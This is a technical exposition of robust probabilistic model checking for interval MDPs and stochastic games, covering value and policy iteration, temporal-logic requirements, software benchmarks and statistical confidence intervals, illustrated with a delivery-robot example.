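If the worst case meets the requirement, the system meets it at the confidence level of the set. If even the best case violates the requirement, the system violates it at the same confidence level. Otherwise, the data are inconclusive. The robot's bounds are 0.4% and 29.5%, so determining whether it meets a requirement of at most 10% would take more data or a better model.

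### When to stop

For an unbounded horizon, many programs stop value iteration when two successive rounds differ by less than some threshold. Haddad and Monmege built a Markov chain on which this rule fails. A run starts midway between two end states, ten moves from each. After every outward move, it continues outward with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, it reaches each end with probability 0.5. They ran PRISM with a threshold of 0.001, and it stopped after ten rounds, giving the probability of reaching one end as about 0.001. A rule based on relative change stopped after 780 rounds at 0.198. PRISM gave no warning in either case. If that end state were a crash, the first answer would understate the risk by a factor of about 500.

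Their remedy is interval iteration, which adds an upper sequence that starts at 1 wherever the risk is not already known to be 0. On the same chain, this took 10,548 rounds and returned the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. For the robot in normal gear, the gap between the sequences after $k$ rounds is $0.8^k$. After ten rounds the bounds are 26.3% and 37.1%, and after 31 they differ by less than 0.001. The upper sequence is the useful one for safety because each of its values is a valid upper bound on the risk, so the calculation can stop at any time.

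However, the upper sequence can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose that before a trip the robot can wait in its bay as often as it likes, or set out and face the worst-case risk of 29.5%. Waiting forever is safe, so the lowest guaranteed risk is 0. But every number from 0 to 0.295 solves the bay's equation, $x=\min(x,\,0.295)$, so a calculation that starts at 1 stops changing at 0.295. The bay is an end component, a group of states in which a policy can keep the system forever. For a designer who minimizes risk, Haddad and Monmege remove the false solutions by merging all the safe end components into one state with risk 0 before the calculation starts.

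They extended the method to interval MDPs in which one party chooses both the actions and the probabilities. That covers the best case for a designer and the worst case when the environment controls everything. Meggendorfer and colleagues handle the case where the designer chooses the actions and nature chooses the probabilities to oppose the designer. They require all distributions in a set to have the same support, meaning the same next states with positive probability. Nature then cannot add or remove an exit from an end component, so merging works much as it does in an ordinary MDP. They also found that, for interval models, PRISM and the newer package IntervalMDP.jl still used stopping rules without a guarantee. The problem affects only unbounded horizons.

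### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration improves the policy rather than improving the values a little in each round. It starts with any memoryless policy and computes its worst-case risk in every state. It then checks whether a different first action would give a lower risk under the worst distribution for that action. If so, it switches to that action and evaluates the policy again.

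The initial policy uses the slow gear, and evaluating it gives a risk of 0.5. Taking one step in normal gear first would give $0.059+0.8\times 0.5=0.459$, so the policy switches to normal gear. Its new risk is 0.295. A step in the slow gear would now give $0.05+0.9\times 0.295=0.316$, which is worse, so the algorithm stops. The algorithm also requires end components to be merged. Without this, if the robot's current policy is to leave the bay, leaving and waiting one step both have a risk of 0.295, so the algorithm finds no improvement and misses the option of waiting forever.

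Suilen and colleagues report that researchers seem to prefer policy iteration for robust MDPs, although other methods do better in experiments on ordinary MDPs. The argument for policy iteration is that it solves fewer inner problems, which matters when the uncertainty set has an awkward shape. Suilen and colleagues knew of no extensive experiment that confirmed this.

### Why the usual linear program fails

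An ordinary MDP can also be solved with a linear program, an optimization problem whose goal and constraints are all linear. For the lowest unsafe probability, the program makes the values as large as possible subject to $x_s\le\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,x_{s'}$ for every action, once the states with risk 0 have been fixed at 0. With nature as an opponent, the constraint becomes

$$x_s\;\le\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,x_{s'} ,$$

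so it is enough that one allowed distribution satisfies the inequality. The solutions then no longer form a convex set. Suppose nature can send the system to either of two states with values $u$ and $v$, so that the constraint is $x\le\max(u,v)$. Both $(x,u,v)=(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ satisfy it, but their midpoint $(1,0.5,0.5)$ does not. Linear programming depends on such midpoints being allowed.

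The difficulty arises because the designer and nature have opposing goals. If nature helps the designer, the inequality must hold for every allowed distribution, and the constraints are convex again. They are also convex when the policy is fixed and only nature chooses, but the inequalities and the direction of optimization are reversed. There may be infinitely many constraints, but duality, a standard linear programming technique, replaces them with a finite number.

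### How hard the exact problem is

Pérez uses this technique to evaluate a fixed policy in polynomial time, and the NP bound for thresholds follows by guessing a policy and evaluating it. These theorems are about discounted reward. Pérez also derives a polynomial running time for robust policy iteration, but only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is held constant. The bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it does not limit the number of rounds needed to compute an unsafe probability, which has no discount.

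Pérez connects the threshold problem with parity games, in which two players move a token around a finite graph whose positions carry numbers, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. If nature may choose any distribution over the next states, it can send the system to any one of them with certainty. A robust MDP can then encode a parity game by way of a game with discounted payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm for the robust threshold problem would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time, which researchers have tried to do for decades without success.

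This lower bound also applies to computing unsafe probabilities. To convert a discounted-cost problem, we first scale its costs to lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the run continues with probability $\gamma$ and ends with probability $1-\gamma$. If it ends, it ends in an unsafe state with probability equal to the current cost. The probability of an unsafe ending is then $(1-\gamma)$ times the expected discounted cost. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the best worst-case unsafe probability exactly would therefore give one for discounted cost, and hence for solving parity games.

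The upper bounds need a separate argument, at least for intervals. Fixing a memoryless policy leaves an interval Markov chain, and Pérez cites earlier work that computes the value of such a chain in polynomial time, so a policy is a short proof that a system can meet a threshold. If the system cannot meet it, a short proof consists of one corner distribution for each state-action pair, which turns the robust MDP into an ordinary MDP that a linear program can check. Both proofs exist because designer and nature each have an optimal memoryless strategy. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, and few researchers expect problems of that kind to be NP-hard. *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) places the threshold problem for long-run average reward in both classes by treating nature as a second player in a finite game.

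### Software and running times

In practice, the size of the model matters more than these worst-case questions. According to Suilen and colleagues, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both support basic analysis of interval MDPs. PRISM makes such models somewhat easier to write, while Storm handles parametric MDPs better.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) is a Julia package that can also run on a graphics processor. Rectangularity makes the inner problems in each round independent, so the processor can solve them in parallel. The package also parallelizes the work within each problem, both sorting the states and distributing the remaining probability among them. Mathiesen and colleagues compared it with PRISM and an older program, bmdp-tool, by computing a worst-case probability over 200 steps for 35 models from the literature. The largest model has 42,634 states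 and three actions but 48 million transitions, or about 376 possible next states per state-action pair. On an ordinary desktop computer, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds to solve it, PRISM took 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl took 372 on the main processor and 30 on the graphics card. For models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the overhead of using the graphics card outweighed the gain.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The same model used 4.88 GB in IntervalMDP.jl and 6.32 GB in PRISM, on a machine with 16 GB. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes a benchmark of a later version of IntervalMDP.jl on simplified models of continuous systems. The benchmark measures precision by the average gap between the upper and lower probability bounds over all states.

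The prototype by Meggendorfer and colleagues accepts uncertainty sets defined by intervals, general linear constraints or balls in three norms. It solved models with a million states in under a minute. It is fast because it works on the robust MDP directly, whereas earlier methods first constructed the game against nature, with a separate move for every corner of every uncertainty set.

### Several agents acting at once

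A delivery robot may share its route with vehicles that have their own goals. Concurrent stochastic games model this situation. In each state, several agents choose actions simultaneously, and their joint choice determines the probability distribution over next states. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) add probability intervals to these games and extend the model checker PRISM-games to solve them for two players or two coalitions.

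Suppose two vehicles meet and each swerves left or right. If they end up on the same side, they crash with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Otherwise they pass safely. A cautious designer treats the other vehicle as an opponent, which makes the game zero-sum, and assumes nature sets the crash probability in the opponent's favor. The sorting algorithm first fixes that probability at 0.3. This gives a table of risks, one for each pair of actions, and a linear program finds the randomized choice with the lowest worst-case risk. Always swerving to the same side has a worst-case risk of 0.3, while tossing a coin reduces it to 0.15. The algorithm by He and Parker repeats these two steps in every state and every round. They prove that for such zero-sum games it makes no difference whether nature chooses before or after the players.

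If the agents' aims are not directly opposed, He and Parker look for a robust Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, whichever allowed transition function is the true one. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if each transition function has a Nash equilibrium, because strategies that are stable under one function can be unstable under another. The algorithm assumes that nature chooses the transition function to minimize the agents' total payoff, and lists the equilibria of the resulting game. For each equilibrium, it then uses an optimistic calculation on an interval MDP to find the most that an agent could gain by deviating under the most favourable transition function. It discards the equilibrium if this gain is too large.

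The tests used existing benchmark games with a small margin around each uncertain probability. For zero-sum games, the robust calculation took at most about twice as long as the ordinary one, on models with up to two million states. On the largest version of a network protocol, it was faster, taking 4,261 seconds instead of 4,670, because the values converged in fewer iterations. Robustness slowed the computation of equilibria far more. For two robots crossing a grid, a model with only 20,450 states, the time rose from 9 seconds to 2,896.

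## Temporal-logic requirements and transitions that may be absent

Many requirements concern the order or repetition of events, which a rule such as "never enter an unsafe state" cannot express directly. For example, a robot may have to lock a door before it enters a corridor, or keep returning to its charger. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements as formulas about a single run. The formula $\mathsf G\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, $\mathsf F\,\varphi$ that it holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi\,\mathsf U\,\psi$ that $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ at every step before it. Operators can be nested, so $\mathsf{GF}\,\text{charger}$ means that the robot visits its charger infinitely often. LTL requirements belong to a larger class, the ω-regular requirements, which are those that a finite automaton can check by reading an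 infinite run.

### A requirement that needs memory

A robot moves between a hall, a door and a corridor. It locks the door whenever it goes there, and it must not enter the corridor until it has locked the door at least once. From the hall, it goes to the door with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, enters the corridor with probability between 0.05 and 0.1, and otherwise stays, with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. From the door, it returns to the hall. The robot's position alone does not determine whether it may enter the corridor, because the hall is the same state before and after the robot has locked the door.

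An automaton supplies the missing memory. It starts in the state "not locked", moves to "locked" when the robot visits the door, and moves to "violated" if the robot enters the corridor first. The product of the interval MDP and the automaton has pairs $(s,q)$ as its states, where $s$ is the robot's position and $q$ the automaton's state. Its intervals come from the original model:

$$\underline P\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}\underline P(s,a,s') & \text{if the automaton moves from } q \text{ to } q' \text{ on reading } s',\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

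and likewise for the upper bounds. The unsafe states are now the pairs that contain "violated", and robust value iteration applies as before. In the hall with the door unlocked, nature picks 0.1 for the corridor, 0.3 for staying and 0.6 for the door. The risk solves $x=0.1+0.3x$, which gives 14.3%. If the engineers had simply marked the corridor as unsafe in the original model, the risk would have been 100%, because the robot keeps returning to the hall and eventually enters the corridor.

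The same reduction works for every safety formula, meaning a formula for which every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. A policy that is memoryless in the product may use memory in the original model. For example, it can choose different actions in the hall depending on whether the robot has already locked the door. The drawback is that, in the worst case, the number of states in the deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula.

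*Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2012) uses a product of this kind to find a policy that maximizes the worst-case probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as much computation as when the probabilities are known.

The product can also make the guarantee more cautious. For example, a robot might pass the same junction twice, turning left each time with the same unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The requirement forbids a left turn followed by a right turn. The product contains the junction twice, once for each state of the automaton, so nature can choose a different probability for each visit. As in the earlier shared-$x$ example, this raises the worst-case probability of a violation from 0.25 to 0.81. Static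 and dynamic uncertainty therefore give different answers here, even though the original model is rectangular and there is no deadline. To get the exact figure for fixed probabilities, *Model-Checking ω-Regular Properties of Interval Markov Chains* (Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger, 2008) requires all copies of a state to use the same distribution, which leads to a harder problem about polynomial inequalities.

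### Probability bounds inside the formula

An LTL formula describes one run, and the engineer asks for the probability that a run satisfies it. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a branching-time logic, puts probability bounds into the formula and allows them to be nested. For example, a PCTL formula can state that with probability at least 0.99 the robot next enters a state from which it reaches its charger with probability at least 0.9. A model checker first finds the states that satisfy the inner statement, then treats them as the target of the outer one.

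Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, studied PCTL on interval Markov chains and found that the static and dynamic readings can give different results for formulas with two or more probability statements. For example, a robot turns left with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise turns right, and the formula states that either a left turn has probability at least 0.5 or a right turn does. Every chain in the set satisfies this formula. Under the dynamic reading, each statement must hold by itself for all of nature's choices, and both fail because nature can choose a probability of 0.4 for either turn.

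Sen and colleagues showed that polynomial memory is enough to check PCTL formulas under both readings. Chatterjee and colleagues lowered the bound to coNP for the dynamic reading. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) then gave a polynomial-time algorithm for interval MDPs and several other convex sets. The algorithm checks that a formula holds for every policy, so the policy and nature optimize in the same direction, and duality keeps the optimization problem small. Its running time also grows in proportion to any step limit in the formula. When the probabilities are known, a program can raise a Markov chain's transition matrix to a high power by repeated squaring, but this shortcut fails when nature may change the matrix at every step.

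The tests by Puggelli and colleagues include a protocol in which several processes toss coins until they agree on a value. A parameter $R$ sets how far the combined tosses must drift before a process decides. With fair coins, increasing $R$ raises the guaranteed probability of agreement on a particular value toward 0.5. The researchers then let one of four processes use a coin whose probabilities could deviate from 0.5 by 1% of that value. Beyond a fairly small $R$, the guaranteed probability fell as $R$ grew, and with a deviation of 15% it quickly dropped to 0. They suggest that a larger $R$ makes the protocol run longer, giving the faulty process more chances to interfere. A designer who assumed fair coins would choose a large $R$, which is the wrong choice if one coin may be slightly biased.

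### When nature can delete a transition

In an ordinary MDP, a model checker handles requirements about infinite behavior in two stages. It first finds end components of the product in which a policy can satisfy the requirement forever, then computes the highest probability of reaching one. The first stage uses only the graph of transitions with positive probability. If a transition's probability interval includes both zero and positive values, nature can change this graph by setting the probability to zero.

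A robot moves between two states, its base and a yard, and must visit the base infinitely often. It always leaves the base for the yard, and in each step in the yard it returns to base with a probability between $\ell$ and 0.2. If $\ell$ is positive, however small, the robot returns from every trip with probability 1, so it satisfies the requirement with probability 1. If $\ell=0$, the return transition may be absent, and the worst-case probability of satisfying the requirement is 0.

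This jump makes the lower bound far more important than it was for the delivery robot. Raising the lower bound on the crash probability from 0 to 0.001 had no effect on the worst case there, but raising the lower bound on the return transition by the same amount changes the guarantee from 0 to 1. That guarantee would still be weak in practice, because with a return probability of 0.001 per step, the robot gets back within 100 steps only 9.5% of the time. A requirement with a deadline avoids both problems, because its probability changes gradually as $\ell$ approaches zero.

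*Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Weininger, Meggendorfer and Křetínský, 2022) gives a larger example, in which a robot moves on a grid of six cells while a force of unknown strength pulls it towards two red cells. In one cell of the bottom row, the probability of staying put may be as high as 1, which would trap the robot. The requirement is to visit green cells infinitely often and red cells only finitely often. The best policy satisfies it with probability 0.7 if the transition probabilities take favorable values within their intervals, and 0 if they take unfavorable ones.

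Chatterjee and colleagues handle deletable transitions in Markov chains with fixed but unknown probabilities by considering every possible graph separately. In each graph, all the transitions that nature has not deleted have positive probability. However, 20 deletable transitions already produce about a million graphs. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) gives an efficient method for chains under the dynamic reading. Weininger and colleagues extended the analysis to models with actions by treating nature as a second player in a game. They compute the best case in polynomial time, but for the worst case they solve a game that can be exponentially larger than the model.

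### Stable and unstable models

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) identifies when the simpler two-stage method is still correct. The paper calls an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of zero, and is therefore either certainly possible or certainly absent. An unstable interval MDP has at least one transition with a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound. In a stable model, all allowed transition functions share one graph, so the first stage is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The second stage uses robust value iteration or another method for computing the probability of reaching a set of states.

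In an unstable model, the two-stage method can underestimate the probability of success. Bahmani and colleagues give an example with two actions. With probability 1/3, the first action leads to a state where success is certain, and otherwise it leads to failure. The second lets nature return the run to the start any number of times. A run that returns forever satisfies the requirement, so nature can't lower the probability of success this way, and always choosing the second action guarantees success with probability 2/3. The two-stage method gives only 1/3 because it counts only runs that reach a state where success is already certain.

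Stability also determines which automata are suitable. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves for the same input, and it accepts a run if some sequence of moves leads to acceptance. Such automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic ones, but in the product the policy has to choose the moves based only on the past. An automaton is called good-for-MDPs if this restriction does not lower the achievable probability in any finite MDP. Bahmani and colleagues prove that good-for-MDPs automata suffice for stable interval MDPs. Unstable models need either deterministic automata or good-for-games automata, in which a player can choose the moves based only on the past even against an opponent.

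The robot with the yard shows why. Every run either visits the base infinitely often or eventually stays in the yard forever, so a requirement that allows either is certain to hold. An automaton for this requirement may have to commit to one of the two at some point. If $\ell=0$, nature deletes the return transition when the policy commits to visiting the base infinitely often, and sets the return probability to 0.2 when the policy commits to staying in the yard. Either way, the product accepts with probability 0, although every run satisfies the requirement. If $\ell$ is positive, committing to visiting the base infinitely often is correct with probability 1.

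Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition has positive probability. This is true even of a rare observed transition whose statistical interval reaches down to zero, but the argument doesn't cover unobserved transitions. In a stable model, each of those must be either impossible or certainly possible, and neither can be proved from a finite sample alone.

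### The game and its size

For unstable models, Bahmani and colleagues turn the product into a stochastic parity game. In each round, the policy picks an action, nature picks a corner of the set of allowed distributions, and the next state is drawn at random from the distribution at that corner. The automaton gives each state a number, and the policy wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

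Listing the corners explicitly can make the game enormous. Suppose an action has $2k+1$ possible next states, each with a probability between half and one and a half times $1/(2k+1)$. At a corner, $k$ probabilities are at their lower bound, $k$ are at their upper bound, and one lies in the middle, so there are

$$(2k+1)\binom{2k}{k}$$

corners. For 21 next states that is 3,879,876. (The paper's version of this example has a slip in the denominators of the bounds, and the count is correct for the bounds given here.) The intervals exclude zero, so stable models have just as many corners. The advantage of a stable model is that an algorithm can find the worst corner by sorting and never has to list the others.

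### Two algorithms for stable models

Both algorithms that Bahmani and colleagues implemented first find the states from which success has probability 1 or 0. For each remaining state, they then compute the probability of success, which the policy maximizes and nature minimizes.

The first algorithm is value iteration with a lower and an upper sequence. As in the example of the robot waiting in its bay, loops can keep the upper sequence at a false solution, so the algorithm multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. It stops when the upper sequence is no longer above the lower one in any state. The upper sequence may fall below the true value, so the algorithm uses it only to decide when to stop, but the lower sequence remains a valid guarantee throughout. A factor close enough to 1 makes the result as accurate as desired. In the proof, the choice of factor depends on how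 fast an optimal policy succeeds, which the user does not know in advance.

The second algorithm improves nature's choices instead of the policy's. It fixes a distribution for every state-action pair, solves the resulting ordinary MDP with a linear program, and then uses sorting to find the worst distributions for the new values. For the delivery robot with two gears, nature might start with a crash probability of 0.01 and a finish probability of 0.19 in the normal gear, and 0.001 and 0.099 in the slow gear. The best policy then uses the slow gear, with a risk of 1%. After nature switches to the worst distributions, the best policy uses the normal gear and the risk rises to 29.5%. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. Stopping after the first round would understate the risk by a factor of almost 30, whereas stopping value iteration early only makes the guarantee more cautious.

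Bahmani and colleagues prefer this order because evaluating a fixed policy against every corner of the uncertainty set would require an exponentially large linear program. But the program is that large only if it lists the corners. The duality technique that Puggelli and colleagues used for intervals avoids listing them, so robust policy iteration doesn't need an exponentially large program either.

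The experiments used drone models with 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and spacecraft models with 3,200 to 7,200 states and up to 6 million transitions. Finding the states with success probability 1 or 0 was relatively quick, and most of the running time went into computing the other probabilities. Simple formulas such as "eventually reach the target" were fast, while "eventually stay at the target forever and never deadlock" was among the slowest. On a model with 1,600 states, the second algorithm settled after about five rounds, each requiring more computation than a round of value iteration. The paper is inconsistent about which algorithm is faster. The main text calls their running times comparable, but the appendix reports that improving nature's choices was faster on every drone model. All the models were stable, so the experiments did not measure how long it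 takes to solve the game for an unstable model.

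## Confidence sets for transition probabilities from a fixed dataset

The uncertainty set was given in the worst-case calculations so far, but in practice engineers build it from counts. Suppose they have recorded $n$ steps from state $s$ under action $a$, and $k$ of them led to $s'$. In a Markov model, each step is an independent draw from the same distribution, so $k$ has the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin with unknown probability of heads $p=P(s,a,s')$. The estimate of $p$ is $\hat p=k/n$. A confidence interval is a range calculated from $k$ and $n$ by a method that gives a range containing $p$ with at least a stated probability, whatever $p$ is.

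The intervals below are valid for a fixed dataset, whose size does not depend on the observed data. Engineers who keep sampling until the bound looks good enough need wider intervals, as *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) explains.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

The simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value:

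$$\Pr(|\hat p-p|\ge c)\;\le\;2e^{-2nc^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to an allowed error probability $\gamma$ and solving for $c$ gives the interval $\hat p\pm c$ with

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}} .$$

The guarantee requires all the model's transition intervals to contain their true probabilities at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of $m$ intervals fails to do so is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. With $\gamma=\delta/m$, that sum is $\delta$. The bound holds even if the intervals are dependent, as those for a single state are because the counts out of that state always add up to $n$.

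The delivery robot has three transitions and $\delta=0.05$, so $\gamma=0.0167$ for each interval. With $n=1{,}000$, the half-width is $\sqrt{\ln(120)/2000}=0.049$. The intervals that gave a worst-case risk of 29.5% used this half-width.

Dividing $\delta$ widens the intervals only a little, because $\gamma$ enters only through a logarithm. The largest model in the tests of IntervalMDP.jl had 48 million transitions. If engineers learned it from 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the half-width would be 0.103, about twice the robot's. The main difficulty is collecting enough data. That model has about 128,000 state-action pairs, so 1,000 samples of each come to 128 million. Even then, a typical transition has a probability of about 0.003, and a margin of 0.1 gives almost no information about it. If the data contain no samples of some pair, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer,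 Abate and Parker, 2026) gives each of that pair's transitions the interval from 0 to 1.

### Clopper–Pearson intervals

Hoeffding's margin is the same for a rare event as for a fair coin, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is 0.016 if $p=0.5$ and 0.003 if $p=0.01$. The Clopper–Pearson interval takes advantage of this by using the binomial distribution itself. Its upper end is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer would have probability $\gamma/2$. Its lower end is the value at which a count of $k$ or more would have probability $\gamma/2$. (If $k=0$ the lower end is 0, and if $k=n$ the upper end is 1.)

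For the robot's ten crashes, the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.020. If the true crash probability were any higher, the chance of ten or fewer crashes in 1,000 steps would be below 0.83%.

| | Estimate | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.010 | 0 to 0.059 | 0.004 to 0.020 |
| Finish | 0.190 | 0.141 to 0.239 | 0.161 to 0.222 |
| Continue | 0.800 | 0.751 to 0.849 | 0.768 to 0.830 |
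| Worst-case risk per trip | 5% | 29.5% | about 11% |

Both columns use the same data, point estimate and 95% confidence level. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineers would need to record about 15,000 steps to lower the bound to 11%. Clopper–Pearson also gives a positive lower bound on the crash probability, so the best case, now 1.8%, no longer depends on a floor set by hand.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is never wider than the Hoeffding interval, whose half-width is $c$. If the true transition probability were $u$, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, an observed frequency of $\hat p$ or less would have probability $\gamma/2$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability by $e^{-2n(u-\hat p)^2}$, so $\gamma/2\le e^{-2n(u-\hat p)^2}$ and therefore $u-\hat p\le c$. The same argument works at the lower end.

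Some other popular intervals are narrower still, but their guarantee fails for certain values of $p$. The textbook Wald interval is $\hat p$ plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation, which is 0 when the data contain no crashes. If the true crash probability is 0.01, a test of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no crashes. The Wald interval then contains only 0, so its real confidence level is at most 63%, whatever level the engineers asked for. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by simulation. Of the eight that work with a fixed number of runs, three used an unsound method by default and three used Hoeffding's bound. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson, which needs at most 9,701 samples to estimate one probability to within 0.01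 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445.

The choice is less clear for the Wilson score interval, whose usual form achieves the stated confidence only on average over all values of $p$. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) therefore uses Clopper–Pearson intervals instead, which are wider, so the safety mechanism built on them permits fewer actions. Hoeffding's inequality is still the conventional choice, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it "as is common". Bayesian credible intervals are another alternative, but they require a prior distribution over $p$.

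### Bounding the whole distribution at once

An alternative to separate intervals is to limit the total error of the estimated distribution. The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute errors over all $K$ possible next states. Half of it equals the largest error that the estimate makes about any set of next states. There are $2^K-2$ sets to check, leaving out the empty set and the full one. Applying the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to each of them, and then the union bound, gives a result usually named after Weissman:

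$$\Pr(\lVert\hat p-p\rVert_1\ge d)\le(2^K-2)\,e^{-nd^2/2},\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^K-2)/\delta\big)}{n}} .$$

In a model with several state-action pairs, each pair gets its own ball and share of $\delta$. The robot has one pair and three next states, so $2^3-2=6$ and $d=0.098$. Three two-sided intervals also use six one-sided inequalities, which is why the two sets produced the same worst distribution.

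When there are more next states, the better choice depends on how many of them are unsafe. With ten next states, 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, each Hoeffding interval has a margin of 0.055, and the $L_1$ ball lets nature move a total probability of 0.070. If only one next state is unsafe, the intervals give the lower risk bound. If five are unsafe, the intervals let nature raise their total probability by up to 0.27, whereas the ball limits the increase to 0.070.

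The radius $d$ grows roughly with the square root of $K$. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves a standard bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure of error, and uses the result to tighten $L_1$ bounds. The improvement to the Kullback–Leibler bound is greatest when there are many outcomes.

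Unlike either of these sets, a Wasserstein ball takes into account how far apart the next states are. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total movement that turns one into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. On a site divided into cells one meter apart, a ball of radius 0.05 meters lets nature move 5% of the probability by one meter, or 1% by five meters. An $L_1$ ball that lets nature move 5% by one meter also lets it move that 5% to the far side of the site. If every pair of different states counts as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is half the $L_1$ distance, so a Wasserstein ball is the same as an $L_1$ ball of twice the radius.

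### Combining the bound with its confidence level

Let $G$ be the event that every interval, or every ball, contains its true value. By the union bound, $\Pr(G)\ge1-\delta$. If $G$ occurs, the uncertainty set contains the true transition function, so the worst-case risk $\overline r(\pi)$ is a valid bound for every policy $\pi$, including one chosen with the same data.

The bound on the risk and the confidence in that bound can be combined into one number. Suppose the engineers deploy the robot only if $\overline r(\pi)\le p$. If $G$ occurs, a deployed robot crashes with probability at most $p$. If $G$ does not occur, which has probability at most $\delta$, the risk could be anything up to 1. Averaged over both the random data and the random trip,

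$$\Pr(\text{the robot is deployed and its trip ends in a crash})\;\le\;p+\delta .$$

With a requirement of 12% and 95% confidence, the sum is 17%.

This average includes the datasets that lead the engineers to reject the robot, so it doesn't bound the risk of a robot that has passed. If a company tests many bad designs, most of the designs that pass may be bad ones that got lucky. How likely that is depends on how common bad designs are, which the engineers can't learn from one robot's test data.

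### The price of rare events

Suppose a test of $n$ steps contains no crashes. If the engineers need only an upper limit on the crash probability and give it the whole 5%, the Clopper–Pearson rule puts the limit $u$ where $n$ clean steps in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad u\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand steps without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability per step, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such steps. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion for the same bound, because its margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps.

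A system that barely meets the requirement, with a true crash probability of exactly one in a million, has a 5% chance of passing such a test by completing three million steps without a crash. If the crash probability is one in ten million, the chance is 74%. A single crash raises the number of steps needed from 3.0 to 4.7 million, provided the engineers planned a test of that length from the start.

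With $p$ at one in a million and a confidence of 95% ($\delta=0.05$), the combined figure $p+\delta$ is still about 5%, almost all of it from $\delta$. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra steps than lowering $p$ by the same factor, because the required number of steps, $\ln(1/\delta)/p$, grows only logarithmically with $1/\delta$. Reducing the sum to one in a million takes about 18 million clean steps, six times as many as before.

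The rule for clean records also changes whether the robust policy uses the robot's slow gear, so a loose statistical method can lead to a worse policy as well as a loose bound. Suppose the test of that gear recorded 1,000 steps, with no crashes, 100 finishes and 900 continuations. With margins of 0.05 on every probability, the slow gear had a worst-case risk of 50%, and the robust policy avoided it. Clopper–Pearson intervals, with $\delta$ divided among the six transitions of both gears, give an upper bound of 0.0055 on its crash probability per step. The worst-case risk is then about 7% in the slow gear and 12% in the normal one, so the robust policy uses the slow gear.

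### Getting more from the same data

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, looked for ways to use fewer samples than the standard recipe of Hoeffding intervals and an equal split of $\delta$. They used better intervals and what is known about the model's structure. An action with one possible next state needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one, because the second probability follows from the first. Probabilities that don't affect the requirement, such as those inside a group of states among which a policy can move freely, need no share of $\delta$.

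Another method estimates only where runs leave part of a model, without estimating the transition probabilities inside that part. The robot's 1,000 steps contained 200 completed trips, ten of which ended in a crash. If each trip is treated as an independent trial, the Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence puts the crash risk per trip at no more than 9.0%. The earlier bound of 11% is higher because it combines the worst crash probability with the worst finish probability, and both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

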